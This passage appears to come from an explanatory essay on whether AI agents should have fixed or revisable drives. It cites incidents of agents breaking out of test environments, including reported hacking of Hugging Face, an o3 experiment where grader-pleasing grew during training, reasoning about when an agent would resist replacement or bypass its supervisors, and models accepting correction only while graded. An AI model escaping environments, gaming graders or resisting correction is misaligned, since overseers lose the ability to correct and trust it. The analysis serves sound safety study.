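LeCun has a simpler explanation for the year's incidents, which also included OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames the people who built leaky test environments.

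LeCun is right that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins. But an agent told that its environment is sealed should stop and check when it sees evidence that it isn't. According to Anthropic, the models had such evidence and gave it too little weight. LeCun's explanation also fits Omohundro's argument better than his own from 2019, because he describes agents that caused harm by pursuing what people had asked for, without any instinct to dominate. His proposal for guardrails makes sense only if doing what one is asked isn't always enough to avoid harm.

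The incidents are better evidence that the models lacked a drive they needed than that they had an unwanted one. They don't show that the models wanted power or had any goal beyond the test. A model with a stronger tendency to avoid harming outsiders, or to stop when its instructions no longer matched what it saw, would have been safer even in a badly built test.

In the o3 experiment, a motive to satisfy the grader grew stronger during training. Together with the evidence above, this is good reason to think that current training can produce motives nobody chose and fail to produce ones that developers want. There is much less evidence that any model has a lasting drive to survive.

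### Fixed drives or revisable motives?

Even if developers could build in any drives they liked, they would still have to decide whether anyone could change them later. Suppose a caller tells the clinic program that he is a doctor, his patient is unconscious and he needs her list of allergies immediately. A fixed rule against giving out records over the phone protects her if he is lying but could kill her if he is telling the truth. A program that can weigh the rule against the situation may save her, but a good enough liar can also talk it into handing over the list.

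Fixed drives protect against manipulation, gradual change during learning and the agent's own bad reasoning, but not against mistakes by the people who fixed them. Revisable motives allow people to correct those mistakes and adapt to new circumstances, but their safety depends on who revises them.

LeCun's paper states, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that the intrinsic cost must not change through learning or "external modifications", because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift. Another module, the configurator, can adjust how the cost works for different tasks, but the basic drives stay the same. This would stop both the agent and hackers from changing those drives. But if the designers have made a mistake like the one about shrunken records, they have to replace the fixed cost or the whole agent. An agent that minimises the old cost has a reason to prevent that, unless its drive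 to submit is strong enough to outweigh that reason.

The effect of making an AI's drives revisable depends on who can revise them. Letting the agent change its own final goals gives people no extra control, and letting every user change them would make the agent only as good as its worst user. Developers usually let users choose the task but keep control of the agent's deeper values, which leaves open who supervises the developers.

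Would a capable agent accept a change to its goals? Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that it can have a reason to if it is unsure what people want. Suppose the clinic program is considering moving most appointments to the evening. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this would be good for patients, with a value of 10, and a 10% chance that it would be bad, with a value of −20. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

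0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the program lets the staff stop the plan, and they do so only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. By its own standards, the program does better if it leaves the staff in control.

This reason disappears if the program is certain about what patients want, because the staff have nothing to tell it. It also weakens if the program doubts their judgement. If they would wrongly stop a third of the good plans, leaving them in control is worth only 6, and the program would do better to go ahead without them. An agent much more intelligent than its supervisors might often think it should go ahead without them, and sometimes it would be right. Developers may therefore want an agent that accepts correction even when it calculates that resisting would be better, much like Yudkowsky's standing rule against attacking humans.

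In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that people who want to align an AI's goals with their own should learn from those who raise children. Unlike Hinton's family comparison, hers treats humans as the parents and the AI as the child. Parents can't hardwire their values into a child. They explain, set an example, insist on a few rules and hope the child will apply the values sensibly when nobody is there to help.

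Anthropic tried something similar with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The long document describes the values and character the company wants the models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It mostly gives reasons instead of rules, so that a model can work out what to do in cases nobody foresaw. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

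In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude can disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid being corrected or shut down. Anthropic asks for this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without realising it. The company wants Claude to hold its values sincerely and still let people change them.

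Even the absolute prohibitions are fixed only as written rules. A language model has no immutable cost module to put them in, so it has to learn them through the same kind of training as everything else. Kim and Kim's results with explanations are encouraging for this approach, but Jose and Stastny's invented documents changed how a model talked about cheating more than how it behaved. The four Claude incidents also happened at a company that puts unusual effort into training its models' values.

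Designers also can't easily tell whether this kind of training has worked. A model that had learned only to satisfy its graders would describe itself as open to correction, and would probably accept correction as long as it thought someone was grading it.
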